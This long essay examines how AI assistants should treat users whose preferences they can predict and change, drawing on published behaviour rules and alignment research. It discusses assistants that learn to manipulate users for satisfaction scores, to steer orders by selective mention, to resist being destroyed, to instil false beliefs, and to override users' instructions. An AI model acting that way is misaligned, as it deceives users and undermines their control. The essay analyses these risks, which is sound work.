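# When an AI assistant knows its user better than the user does

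## What helpfulness and autonomy assume about a user's self-knowledge

Companies that build AI assistants, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, publish rules for how the assistants should behave. These rules commonly say that an assistant should be helpful and should respect the user's autonomy, which means letting her run her own life by her own judgement. Both norms assume that the user is the best source on what she wants, and that her wants exist before the assistant starts helping her. These assumptions are harder to defend when a system can predict a person's preferences better than she can, and can also change them.

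*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow the first request or the second.

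Suppose also that the assistant has handled Alice's orders, calendar and messages for a year. From these it has built a user model, meaning the information a system stores or infers about a person and uses to predict them. The assistant can predict more reliably than Alice can that she will regret tonight's burger but would not regret a pizza with her sister on Saturday. It can also predict which sentence would make her cancel the order. Real systems may fall well short of this, but the norms still need to cover whatever predictive ability those systems have.

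### Predicting a person and shifting a person

Predicting Alice is different from influencing her, which means changing what she believes, chooses or wants. An assistant could forecast her regret perfectly and have no way to change what she wants. A billboard can make her hungry without any model of her. The two abilities combine when the assistant can predict how Alice will respond to each thing it might say, because choosing what to say then comes close to choosing the outcome.

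Respect for autonomy usually treats the user as the authority on what she wants, and an assistant that can predict her better than she can challenges that norm. Her authority can mean that she knows best what she wants or that she has the right to decide. Better prediction weakens only the claim that she knows best, by exposing limits in her self-knowledge, which is how accurately she can report or predict her own traits, motives, choices and later satisfaction. Alice can be wrong about how she will feel at midnight and still have the right to choose her dinner. Improving the user model therefore weakens the argument that assistants should defer because users usually know best, but not the argument that they should defer because users have the right to run their own lives.

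Shifting does more damage to the owner's kind of authority. If the assistant produced the desire that Alice now acts on, the decision is less clearly hers.

It also causes trouble for helpfulness, which needs a target that the help does not alter. In a variation on their case, Carroll and colleagues suppose that the developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and that during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging good eating habits. Its best strategy is then to ignore her original request and support her unhealthy routine. Alice ends up sincerely content and even endorses what the assistant did, so a survey of her satisfaction at that point would not detect the problem. Yet the Alice who made the first request might find this outcome horrifying and call the influence manipulative.

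The same paper states the difficulty mathematically. Engineers often describe step-by-step decisions with a Markov decision process, which has states *s*, actions *a*, a probability for each next state *s′*, and a reward function *R(s, a, s′)* that scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total score. When engineers use *R* to represent what a person wants, they assume that it stays fixed.

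Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Their reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she rates an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state can change. A transition rule, *T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)*, gives the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the assistant's action *a*.

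Suppose Alice can be in one of two cognitive states, worried or relaxed, and the assistant can either encourage her to eat well or soothe her. Always encouraging her is the best policy if every step is judged by worried Alice's reward function, and always soothing her is best if every step is judged by relaxed Alice's. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" when, as here, no single policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. Adding Alice's cognitive state, θ, to the description of the state does not remove the ambiguity, because it specifies which cognitive state she is in at each step but not which reward function should be used to judge the policy.

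The mathematics can't always settle that either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same formal structure can reverse people's intuitions about whether the influence is welcome. If Alice's worry were a groundless terror of ordinary food, soothing it would look like good care, but the equations would be the same. The assistant's designers therefore have to judge which changes in Alice are legitimate.

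### What "what Alice wants" can mean

People use the phrase for several different things, and arguments about assistants often turn on which one the speaker has in mind.

A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants, and Alice has stated two that conflict. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices suggest she wants. If Alice has ordered burgers on most Fridays, those orders suggest she wants the burger, but asking the assistant to refuse her was also a choice, and it suggests she doesn't.

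An *informed preference* is what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. For Alice, those facts might include her latest blood results and how she will feel in the morning. She might still want the burger. Nobody can observe this preference directly, so the assistant has to estimate it, and if it misjudges Alice, it will misjudge what would help her.

A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Alice's original request suggests one, since she did not want a passing craving to determine what happened. She may have another, that the assistant should not talk her out of worrying.

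*Autonomy* alone does not decide the case, because Alice used her own judgement both times. *Paternalism* is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. It is soft when the choice was uninformed or not voluntary, and hard when the person knew what she was doing and chose freely. Blocking the order would be soft paternalism if Alice has badly misread what is in the meal, and hard if she knows the contents and the risks. Her earlier request complicates the label, though, because an assistant that refuses when she told it to can fairly claim to be following instructions.

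*Persuasion* is changing a person's mind by offering reasons they can weigh. The assistant might remind Alice that she set the rule after a bad check-up and ask whether anything has changed. *Manipulation* is influence that wrongs a person by the way it works on them, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A plausible example is an assistant that waits until Alice is tired and feeling guilty, then mentions her father's heart attack in the wording its user model predicts she will find hardest to resist. The heart attack may be real and even relevant, which is part of why manipulation is hard to define.

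### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and lists five things for Claude to attend to, including immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata. Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. Final goals are the aims behind the request, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one the user mentioned. Background desiderata are unspoken standards, such as staying in the same programming language.

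The remaining two are autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy covers the user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concern but should then try to fix it the user's way. Wellbeing means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. Askell and colleagues want Claude to do this "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

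Several passages limit how far Claude may act on its own interpretation of a person. It should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is ambiguous. Reliance on Claude is acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, as with someone who wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Askell and colleagues say Claude can express concern but should leave the decision to that person. They assume self-knowledge most explicitly when they ask Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". An assistant that knew its user better than the user does would call that ability into doubt.

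On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI now organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation and explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. None of the five values has well-being in its name. The closest is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

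*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI passage on a problem very close to Alice's. The passage warns against two opposite failures. A model that only follows instructions literally or chases immediate approval is of little use in situations that nobody fully anticipated. But OpenAI also thinks that a model undermines human agency, "risking paternalism or worse", if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think longer. For example, if she might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz puts it more bluntly, saying that the AI should warn people that they are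 being idiots but still let them go ahead.

The new Spec also covers how an assistant may use remembered information. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, highlights the rule that preferences inferred from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. A model should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. In unclear or sensitive cases, it should disclose its assumption or ask. These rules describe intended behaviour, and Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

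### Where the provisions pull apart

Alice's order brings the items on Anthropic's list into conflict. Her immediate desire is the burger, and her final goal, at least until tonight, was better health. Respect for her autonomy supports both requests, because tonight's dinner is her decision and so was binding herself in advance. She arranged to rely on the assistant for restraint, which looks like the sort of reliance a person endorses on reflection. The assistant could ask her what she wants, but Askell and colleagues also count it as a fault for Claude to ask more than necessary when it carries out simple tasks for people, and ordering dinner is a simple task.

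The examples of the unwise bug fix and the dangerous activity suggest that Claude should probably remind Alice of her earlier request, then place the order if she insists. That is a reasonable reading, but it denies Alice the refusal she asked for. People who know they will weaken later have good reason to want a commitment that holds, and an assistant that always yields to the latest request cannot give them one.

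OpenAI's rules give a similar result. The prediction that Alice will regret the burger is an inference, so it cannot override her explicit order, however accurate it is. But her original request was also explicit, and she plainly meant it to last, so the rule about inferred preferences does not settle which request the assistant should follow. The rule about one-off requests helps a little, because it means the assistant should not conclude from one burger that Alice has given up on healthy eating for good unless she makes that clear.

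Raising considerations and helping the user reflect is harder than it looks when the assistant can predict how the user will respond. In the angry email example, the assistant is like a friend who says "sleep on it" without knowing what the sender will do. Alice's assistant can predict with near certainty that she will cancel if it mentions the check-up and go ahead if it mentions only the calories. Both reminders are true and relevant, and saying nothing also has a predictable result. Both companies forbid or restrict manipulation, but an honest assistant still has to choose what to mention, and here that choice largely determines what Alice eats. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. The email example is open to that complaint, since hardly anyone objects to a pause before sending it.

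There are five competing views on what an assistant in this position should do. The first is that it should do what the user says, so Alice's own words settle the matter and the forecast of her regret can at most justify a warning. The second is that it should do what she would want if she were better informed, which makes the forecast evidence about what it means to help her. Paternalists would let the assistant override Alice for her own good, and hard paternalists would allow this even when she knows the risks and still wants the food. Some researchers focus on how developers train the assistant rather than on the dinner order, and want it to have no incentive to change what its users want. Others would let the assistant change Alice's mind by persuasion but not by manipulation.

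## The view that an assistant should do what the user says

On the simplest of the five views, the assistant should carry out the user's instructions, within the limits of the law and other people's safety. It may check that Alice meant what she typed, but if she still wants the burger after a warning, it should comply.

The epistemic argument for this view is that Alice knows best what is good for her. People often confuse it with arguments that would hold even if somebody else knew better. Better prediction could weaken only the epistemic argument, so the strength of the view depends on the other arguments.

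### Mill's argument from knowledge

The classic version of this view comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) against laws and social pressure that restrain adults in matters that mainly concern themselves. He wrote that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders who interfere have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which they may well misapply to the individual even if true. Mill added that, except in cases of close attachment, each person cares far more about her own well-being than others do.

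A good enough user model undermines the claims about knowledge. Alice's assistant has a year of her orders and messages, so it does not rely on a general presumption about burgers. The claim about caring still holds. The company that runs the assistant has a smaller stake in Alice's life than she does, and it has interests of its own, so its greater knowledge does not make it a better judge.

Still, the damage to Mill's case is serious. He thought the strongest argument against public interference in personal conduct was that the public would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. That argument depends on error rates, so it would favor interference by a system that made fewer errors than Alice. The defender of obedience can reply that the assistant is better at predicting regret, which is only part of what matters to her. Alice may regret the burger every time and still think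 a Friday ritual is worth some regret. But this reply may hold only for now, since a better user model might capture that too.

### What survives better prediction

In ordinary life, we listen to people who make accurate predictions about us, and sometimes trust them a great deal, but their accuracy does not give them the right to decide for us. A surgeon may know better than his patient that she will regret refusing a knee operation. He can tell her so and show her the figures, but he may not operate until she agrees. Similarly, an old friend who foresaw the end of her last three relationships has no right to decide about the fourth.

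One explanation is that people have a right to decide about their own lives. Mill thought personal decisions should rest with those who must live with the consequences. Others may offer advice and even press it on someone, but "he himself is the final judge". This principle does not refer to knowledge, but a critic can ask what supports it. If people have the right only because they usually choose well for themselves, it still rests on the epistemic argument.

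Mill's case for the value of choosing avoids this problem. He held that judgement, foresight and self-control grow with use, as muscles do, and that people use them only when making choices. He considered someone whom others guide along a good path and keep out of harm without his using any of these abilities, and asked what that person's worth as a human being would be. Life with a perfect assistant would be similar. If an assistant quietly prevented every order Alice would regret, she would have better dinners but would not get better at choosing them. Mill's objection therefore applies even if the guidance is always right.

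I would not put too much weight on this for a single meal.

The argument is weaker still for fatal mistakes, since people cannot learn from them. Alice may also prefer to use her judgement at work and leave food to a machine. The argument can even count against obedience. If she tells the assistant to choose all her meals, friends and holidays from now on, obeying her respects that choice but takes away thousands of later ones.

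The argument from power gets stronger as assistants get better at predicting their users. If an assistant can set aside Alice's decisions whenever they conflict with its model of her, then whoever controls that model, whether the developer, an advertiser or an intruder, controls part of her life. She would struggle to contest an override, because the assistant would justify it by saying that her view of herself is less reliable than its own. A model that can predict what she will regret can probably also predict which excuses she will accept. The argument doesn't show that any particular override would harm her, but it is a reason not to give assistants this power, and its strength depends on what outside checks exist.

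Mill opposed constraint, but an assistant that declines to order Alice a burger does not stop her from phoning the restaurant. A friend may likewise decline to drive her there, since the friend's car and time are the friend's own. The assistant, however, acts on Alice's behalf and with her money, so its refusal is more like a bank's refusal to release her savings. This comparison gets stronger the more Alice depends on the assistant.

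### Saying what one wants as making up one's mind

The right to decide needs a basis other than good self-knowledge, and a theory of first-person authority may supply one. First-person authority is the special standing that people's statements about their own minds normally have. If Alice says she wants to leave her job, others accept it unless they have good reason not to. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran rejects the natural explanation of this authority, which is that people can observe their own minds in a way that others can't.

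In his *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), Moran distinguishes two kinds of question a person can ask about her own mind. "What was I about to do?" is theoretical, and she answers it by discovering an intention she already had. "What am I going to do now?" is deliberative, and she answers it by deciding. Questions about belief can also be deliberative. If Alice is asked whether she believes her neighbours own a dog, she thinks about the neighbours and the barking rather than examining herself for signs of a belief. Moran calls an answer reached this way an avowal. Alice can learn what she believes by avowal because her conclusion about the dog normally settles her belief about it.

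Moran supports the theory with a thought experiment, which McGeer retells in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007). A woman has complete and faultless information about her own mental states but cannot affect them. She knows her own mind the way a telepath knows someone else's. Jane Heal, discussing Moran, describes a similar woman who reliably diagnoses her own mental states as a psychoanalyst might, including states she does not endorse. Both women know their minds very well but lack something ordinary people have. In a passage McGeer quotes, Moran suggests that the main point of a person's first-person authority may be "that it is up to him" what he thinks, rather than that he knows it best.

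An assistant with a perfect model of its user is in the telepath's position. It may answer the theoretical question of what Alice will choose tonight better than she can, but it cannot answer her deliberative question of what to choose, because answering that means making the decision, which a forecast does not do. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference with neuroscientists who implant a chip that controls a person's thoughts and behaviour. They promise to do nothing out of character and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and so predicts that she will walk, but she has not decided to.

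This argument shows that a prediction cannot replace a decision, but not that anyone has to act on the decision. The assistant could accept that Alice has made up her mind and still refuse her order. McGeer fills part of this gap by arguing that people owe one another deference about their own minds insofar as they treat one another as rational, responsible agents. If the assistant answers Alice's order only with a forecast of her regret, it treats her as something to manage. This gives it a strong moral reason to comply, though other moral reasons could outweigh it.

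### When people decide one thing and do another

Habits and addictions are the hard test for Moran's theory, because it applies only to the extent that a person's reasons determine her attitudes. In his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran calls this capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect". A phobia can persist after someone concludes that there is nothing to fear. Desire is a harder case than belief, since someone can judge a trip to Geneva worth wanting and not want it at all. Alice can likewise sincerely conclude that fast food is not worth having and still crave it.

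George Ainslie describes the puzzle of addiction as why someone repeatedly chooses what she often sees as the poorer option, even while trying to stop. If a smoker who is trying to quit asks an assistant to order cigarettes at midnight, her request conflicts with her stated wish to quit. Baumeister (2017) reviewed the evidence on addicted smokers and found that their smoking keeps many signs of voluntary behaviour and that they generally seem able to abstain and quit. He suggests that addictive smoking may resemble a habit that runs its course unless the smoker makes an effort to counter it, though he acknowledges that opinions differ widely. If he is right, the smoker chose to order the cigarettes just as she chose to try to quit, which is a reason not to ignore the order as a mere symptom of addiction.

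Forecasts about resolutions are especially discouraging. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) gives reasons for doubt, including the statistics on broken commitments and the known pull of temptation. Suppose the assistant gives Alice a one in five chance of keeping a resolution. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will do it, so we can sometimes rationally believe we will succeed against the evidence. *The Promising Puzzle* points out that a rule against promising when the odds are poor seems to exclude promises to stay faithful or quit smoking, which are among the most important that people make.

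Alice should not ignore the odds either. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe the difficulty as using evidence in a decision without turning the decision into an estimate of what one will do. An assistant can help by telling Alice "You usually give in after late meetings", which she can plan around, rather than "You will give in", which invites her to treat the matter as closed.

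Planning around a weakness may mean asking for outside help, and Moran and McGeer disagree about such help. Moran thinks that a person who produces an attitude in herself by training, drugs or the cooperation of friends remains passive towards it. McGeer replies that such methods can be part of governing oneself. Her example is a trainee pilot who knows that her bodily sensations can mislead her in flight, and who relies on warning buzzers and an attentive co-pilot to keep her eyes on the instruments. McGeer's account fits ordinary life better, since many sensible people rely on aids such as alarm clocks. On her account, Alice's request for refusals is a way of carrying out Alice's own decision, so an assistant that looks only at her latest instruction would miss part of what she has told it.

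### An assistant that preserves the user's options

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) makes a formal proposal related to the obedience view. Under this proposal, an AI system should preserve and increase people's power, defined as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The system does not try to learn which goals a person actually has. It needs a model of how the world works and of how people would act if they had a given goal.

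For each possible goal *g*, Heitzig and Potham calculate a capability *C*<sub>g</sub>. It equals 1 if the person has already attained the goal. Otherwise it is the probability that she will attain it, discounted for delay. They then combine the capabilities into a measure of her power:

*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> *C*<sub>g</sub><sup>ζ</sup>

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability, and they suggest setting it to 2. Leaving delay aside, if Alice can get either of two dinners for certain, her power is log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If each order succeeds only 90% of the time, her power falls to about 0.7 bits. If a coin toss picks her dinner whatever she says, her power is −1 bit. Further formulas combine power across people, with extra weight on those who have least, and across time and uncertain futures. The system then favours actions that lead to higher totals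 but does not maximise them, because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power.

Such a system would usually follow instructions, because instructions are how a person picks out one goal from the many she could pursue. If the system ignored Alice's orders, she could not get most dinners. This would still be true if the system learned to predict her favourite dinner, since the formula gives her actual goals no special weight.

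The system also has a reason to ask for confirmation, because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants one of two actions and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The system acts only when her order and all her confirmations agree, and otherwise starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, their formula gives a capability of 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. One confirmation is best, because the delay and false alarms from a second outweigh the errors it prevents. The system eventually obeys, because the person could never reach her goal if it refused for ever.

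The system makes binding commitments for a related reason. People plan better when they know how it will respond, so it gains by visibly ruling out some of its own future actions. The proof assumes a single, perfectly rational person, which leaves out anyone who wants a commitment because she expects her resolve to weaken. Still, being able to switch on a refusal would plausibly increase Alice's power, if the model of her behaviour includes lapses and her possible goals include a month without fast food.

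Much therefore depends on how the system models human error. In the confirmation example, mistakes are independent accidents, like pressing the wrong button. A craving is different, because Alice will confirm the burger as often as the assistant asks. Heitzig and Potham also sketch a richer model in which people sometimes act from habit and reason better in some situations than in others. That would give the system an incentive to ask Alice to choose when she is thinking clearly, say at lunch and not late at night. This is considerate, but it also means the system influences her answer by choosing when to ask.

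Another difficulty is that Heitzig and Potham's measure treats all goals alike, so forty burger toppings could count as forty goals and avoiding a heart attack as one. The measure does give health some indirect weight, because illness would reduce what Alice can do later. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the result, and suggest counting each possible state of the world as a goal instead. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) criticise an earlier model of assistance, in which a robot helps with whatever goal a human sets, because helping with a trivial goal satisfies it as well as helping with an important one. They would require assistance to advance the plans and projects that matter to the person.

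Because that weight is indirect, a system built to protect Alice's power to choose may sometimes overrule her choices. By Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the system would provide the means of self-harm only if it expected the person not to use them that way. It would usually let people pause it but would probably prevent them from destroying it, since that would permanently remove its help. It might even give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour if this helped them attain their goals. These results come from small theoretical models and informal reasoning, and have not yet been tested in experiments with people.

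### Slips, impulses and steered orders

Critics of obedience point out that it serves whatever the user says, even if she misspeaks or lacks information. Slips are easy to catch, since an assistant that receives an order for eleven burgers can ask whether Alice meant one. Asking is less likely to help when she lacks information, because she may confirm an order that she would cancel if she knew more. A theorem discussed under the next view shows when obedience leaves the user worse off in this way.

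For impulses, a defender of obedience can instead let Alice decide in advance how she may change her mind. For example, she might say that if she cancels her food rule, the change takes effect the next morning. If she asked for a burger tonight, the assistant would then refuse because of her earlier instruction, without relying on its forecast of her regret. This gives people the commitments they want only if they think to ask for them. It also assumes that Alice is entitled to bind her later self, who may disagree.

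The more damaging objection is that the assistant can steer what the user tells it to do. It can predict that Alice will cancel her order if it mentions her check-up and go ahead if it mentions only the calories. If its training rewarded completed orders, it could learn to mention only the calories, and it would still be following her every instruction. The order might be in character for her, but that wouldn't rule out steering, since the lunchtime walk that the neuroscientists arranged with their chip was in character too. Alice's case is less extreme because she does weigh what the assistant tells her. Even so, a rule about following instructions doesn't distinguish good ways of obtaining them from bad ones. The obedience view therefore needs a separate rule against manipulation, which requires someone to define manipulation.

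In Alice's case, the view gives a clear answer only if her instructions were clear. Her request for refusals did not say whether she could withdraw it in the middle of a craving, and the assistant should have asked her when she set the rule. Since it did not, the plain version of the view has the assistant remind her of the rule and then order the burger, as the companies' rules seemed to. If the rule is back in force on Saturday, it will also cover the pizza with her sister, which the assistant predicts she would not regret. However confident the assistant is in that prediction, the view requires it to ask her before making an exception.

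## The view that an assistant should do what the user would want if better informed

On this view, the assistant should serve Alice's informed preference, whereas on the obedience view her order settles what it should do. Her orders are evidence of her informed preference, and they are usually a good guide to it, but sometimes they mislead. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. A bartender who knew this would not pour it, and hardly anyone would say she had ignored his wishes.

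The case of Alice's burger is harder, because she knows what she is ordering. On this view, the assistant should still weigh her order against everything else it knows, including her blood results, her dinners over the past year and its forecast that she will regret the burger.

### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a mathematical case for sometimes disobeying. They model a person supervising a robot, meaning any automated system. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Both aim to get her as much value as possible. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a lunch might be taste, price and salt. The weights, written θ, represent how much she cares about each feature. She knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her orders.

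Her orders are imperfect. Milli and colleagues assume that she is *noisily rational*, so that she orders better actions more often but not always:

P(order *a*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a*) / β)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the action's value to her and β sets the amount of noise. When β is close to 0 she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large she orders almost at random.

Suppose Alice chooses between soup, worth 1 to her, and a sandwich, worth 0, and that β is 2. The formula gives soup a weight of exp(1/2), about 1.65, and the sandwich a weight of exp(0), which is 1, so she orders soup about 62% of the time (1.65/2.65). An obedient assistant therefore delivers an average value of 0.62. An assistant that has learned her preference always brings soup. It follows only about 62% of her orders, but by disobeying the rest it averages 1, a gain of 0.38 per lunch.

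Milli and colleagues prove three theorems about this gain. Their best possible robot works out from her orders how likely each set of weights is, averages the sets in proportion to their likelihood, and takes the action that scores highest on that average. By Theorem 1, this robot's expected score is never lower than an obedient robot's, and the two are equal only if it would obey every time. It can always obey, so it departs from an order only when another action has a higher expected score. Theorem 2 covers any robot whose estimate of the weights converges on the truth. Its gain approaches the largest possible, 0.38 in the lunch example, and it ends up following her orders only as often as they are best for her. By Theorem 3, the best robot obeys blindly if and only if she always orders what is best for her. If she never errs, every set of weights that fits her past orders also makes her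 latest order the right one, so the robot has no reason to refuse it.

A designer therefore has to accept some disobedience to get any of the gain. The worse a person's orders are, the larger the gain eventually becomes, although the robot learns more slowly from noisy orders.

In this model, the assistant needs surprisingly little evidence to overrule someone. Suppose it starts with no idea which lunch Alice prefers. Each order for soup multiplies the odds that she prefers soup by 1.65, and each order for a sandwich divides them by the same amount. After six orders for soup and four for sandwiches, she asks for another sandwich. The odds that she prefers soup are now 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62%, so the best assistant brings soup. It overrules her because value in this model depends only on which lunch arrives, not on whether she was refused. If each refusal lowered the value to her by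 0.5, through annoyance or lost dignity, the assistant would need to be more than 75% sure that she preferred soup. If each refusal lowered it by 1, the assistant would never refuse. The model also leaves out the option of asking her.

Milli and colleagues do not recommend building their best robot yet, because its model of the person will almost certainly be wrong. Suppose the assistant tracks taste, price and salt, but Alice buys sandwiches partly because a friend owns the shop. The assistant's model leaves out friendship, so it treats her loyalty as noise and keeps correcting it. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots that lacked some of the features a person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

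This leads Milli and colleagues to favour a cruder way of learning, in which the robot picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable and ignores any earlier assumptions about what people tend to want. Unlike the best robot, it then follows her first order whenever some possible set of weights would justify it, and acts the same way even if it misjudges how error-prone she is. The cruder method also lets the robot test its model by obeying the first ten orders and checking how often its own guess, made from each order alone, would have led it to obey anyway. If it would not nearly always have obeyed, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should go on obeying.

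User models have improved since 2017, which weakens this advice, but the reason for it remains. An assistant with a year of Alice's messages would probably know about the friend in the sandwich shop. It would still mistake her choices for errors when the messages leave out her reasons.

### Users who are still finding out what they like

The person in this model knows exactly what she wants and errs only in acting on it. Theorem 1 would still hold without that assumption, because an assistant can always just obey, but only if the assistant correctly models how her orders go wrong. People who don't yet know their own tastes make different mistakes from people who know what they want but slip in acting on it.

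*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such people. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. In the assistive version, the person requests a machine and the robot decides which one to play. The person then sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests.

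If the user already knows what she likes, the robot can simply choose whatever she has requested most often, and on average it makes only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose Alice's first Thai curry is bad. She goes back to burgers, the robot takes this as proof that she prefers them, and neither finds out that she would have loved most Thai food. Chan and colleagues prove that a pair like this can get stuck on the worse option permanently. They also prove that the robot can help if the person most often requests whatever has turned out best so far. It makes her try every option now and then, more and more rarely, and otherwise chooses her most frequent request.

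They then simulated five kinds of learner, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. Help based on a correct model of the learning improved the results of all four learners who had much room for improvement. Help based on the assumption that the learner already knew her preferences left four of the five worse off than no help.

One simulated learner repeats any choice that pleased her and switches after any that disappointed her. She does badly on her own because she abandons good options after one bad result. With the right robot, she can in theory do as well as the best possible player, because each request reveals exactly how her previous choice turned out. An assistant's ability to help therefore depends partly on what a user's requests reveal about past results, and someone who chooses well alone may reveal less.

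In a variant where the robot moves first, its training led it to choose evenly among the options at the start, which let the person learn what each was like. It then watched what she requested, and finally chose for her. On this account, a helpful assistant may begin by ignoring what Alice says she wants so that she can find out what she likes. However, the learners were simple computer strategies, and each machine's payouts followed a fixed pattern. If a month of curries changes Alice's tastes instead of revealing them, the model does not apply, and someone has to decide which of her tastes should count.

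### Why choices alone cannot show what someone wants

Both models assume that people err in some known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such an assumption, an observer can infer almost nothing about what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents her wants, and a planner *p*, which contains all her biases and turns *R* into behaviour, written *p*(*R*). They also assume, in the observer's favour, that it can already predict perfectly what she will do in any situation.

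Suppose Alice orders salad from Monday to Thursday and a burger on Friday. One reading is that she likes burgers on Fridays and salad on the other days, so she gets what she wants. Another is that she wants to eat healthily all week but gives in on Fridays because she is tired. Both readings fit all her past orders and predict all her future ones, but bringing her the burger helps her only if the first is right. Her orders also fit the absurd reading that she wants the opposite of everything she orders and always chooses as badly as possible.

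Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't settle such ties. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. The shortest readings include some that nobody would accept, for instance that Alice wants nothing and merely behaves as she does, or that she wants to do whatever she does. Any sensible reading also has an opposite, with her wants and her planning both reversed, that is about as short. The two argue that sensible readings are probably longer than the absurd ones because they have to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large the mistakes are.

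This is a serious problem for the idea that an assistant could know what Alice wants because it can predict her. Even perfect prediction can't by itself show which of these readings is right. The forecast that she will regret the burger doesn't settle the question, because regret is more behaviour and also has two readings. It may be her considered verdict on the burger, or it may be low mood after a bad night's sleep.

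People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as, perhaps, that a calm choice reveals more than a hurried one. They call these normative assumptions, and an assistant would need some too. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that it is a poor assumption to treat people's mistakes as random noise, because people err in systematic ways, for example by fearing losses more than they value equal gains. Programmers could list the known biases, but they would miss any that psychologists have yet to discover. A system that tried to learn the biases from behaviour would run into Armstrong and Mindermann's result again.

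Armstrong and Mindermann also describe what they call "the darker side" of Milli and colleagues' argument. If a person is not fully rational, a machine can serve her estimated preferences better by taking control away from her, or by changing her so that she pursues them more efficiently. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination. Some developers hold a separate view, that assistants should have no incentive to do either.

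### The ideal adviser

Philosophers worked on informed preference long before engineers did, mostly as a theory of what is good for a person. According to a full-information theory, what is good for Alice is whatever she would want if she had all the relevant facts vividly in mind and made no errors of reasoning. The simplest version goes wrong because a fully informed Alice would have no use for a book about nutrition, but the actual Alice might benefit from reading one.

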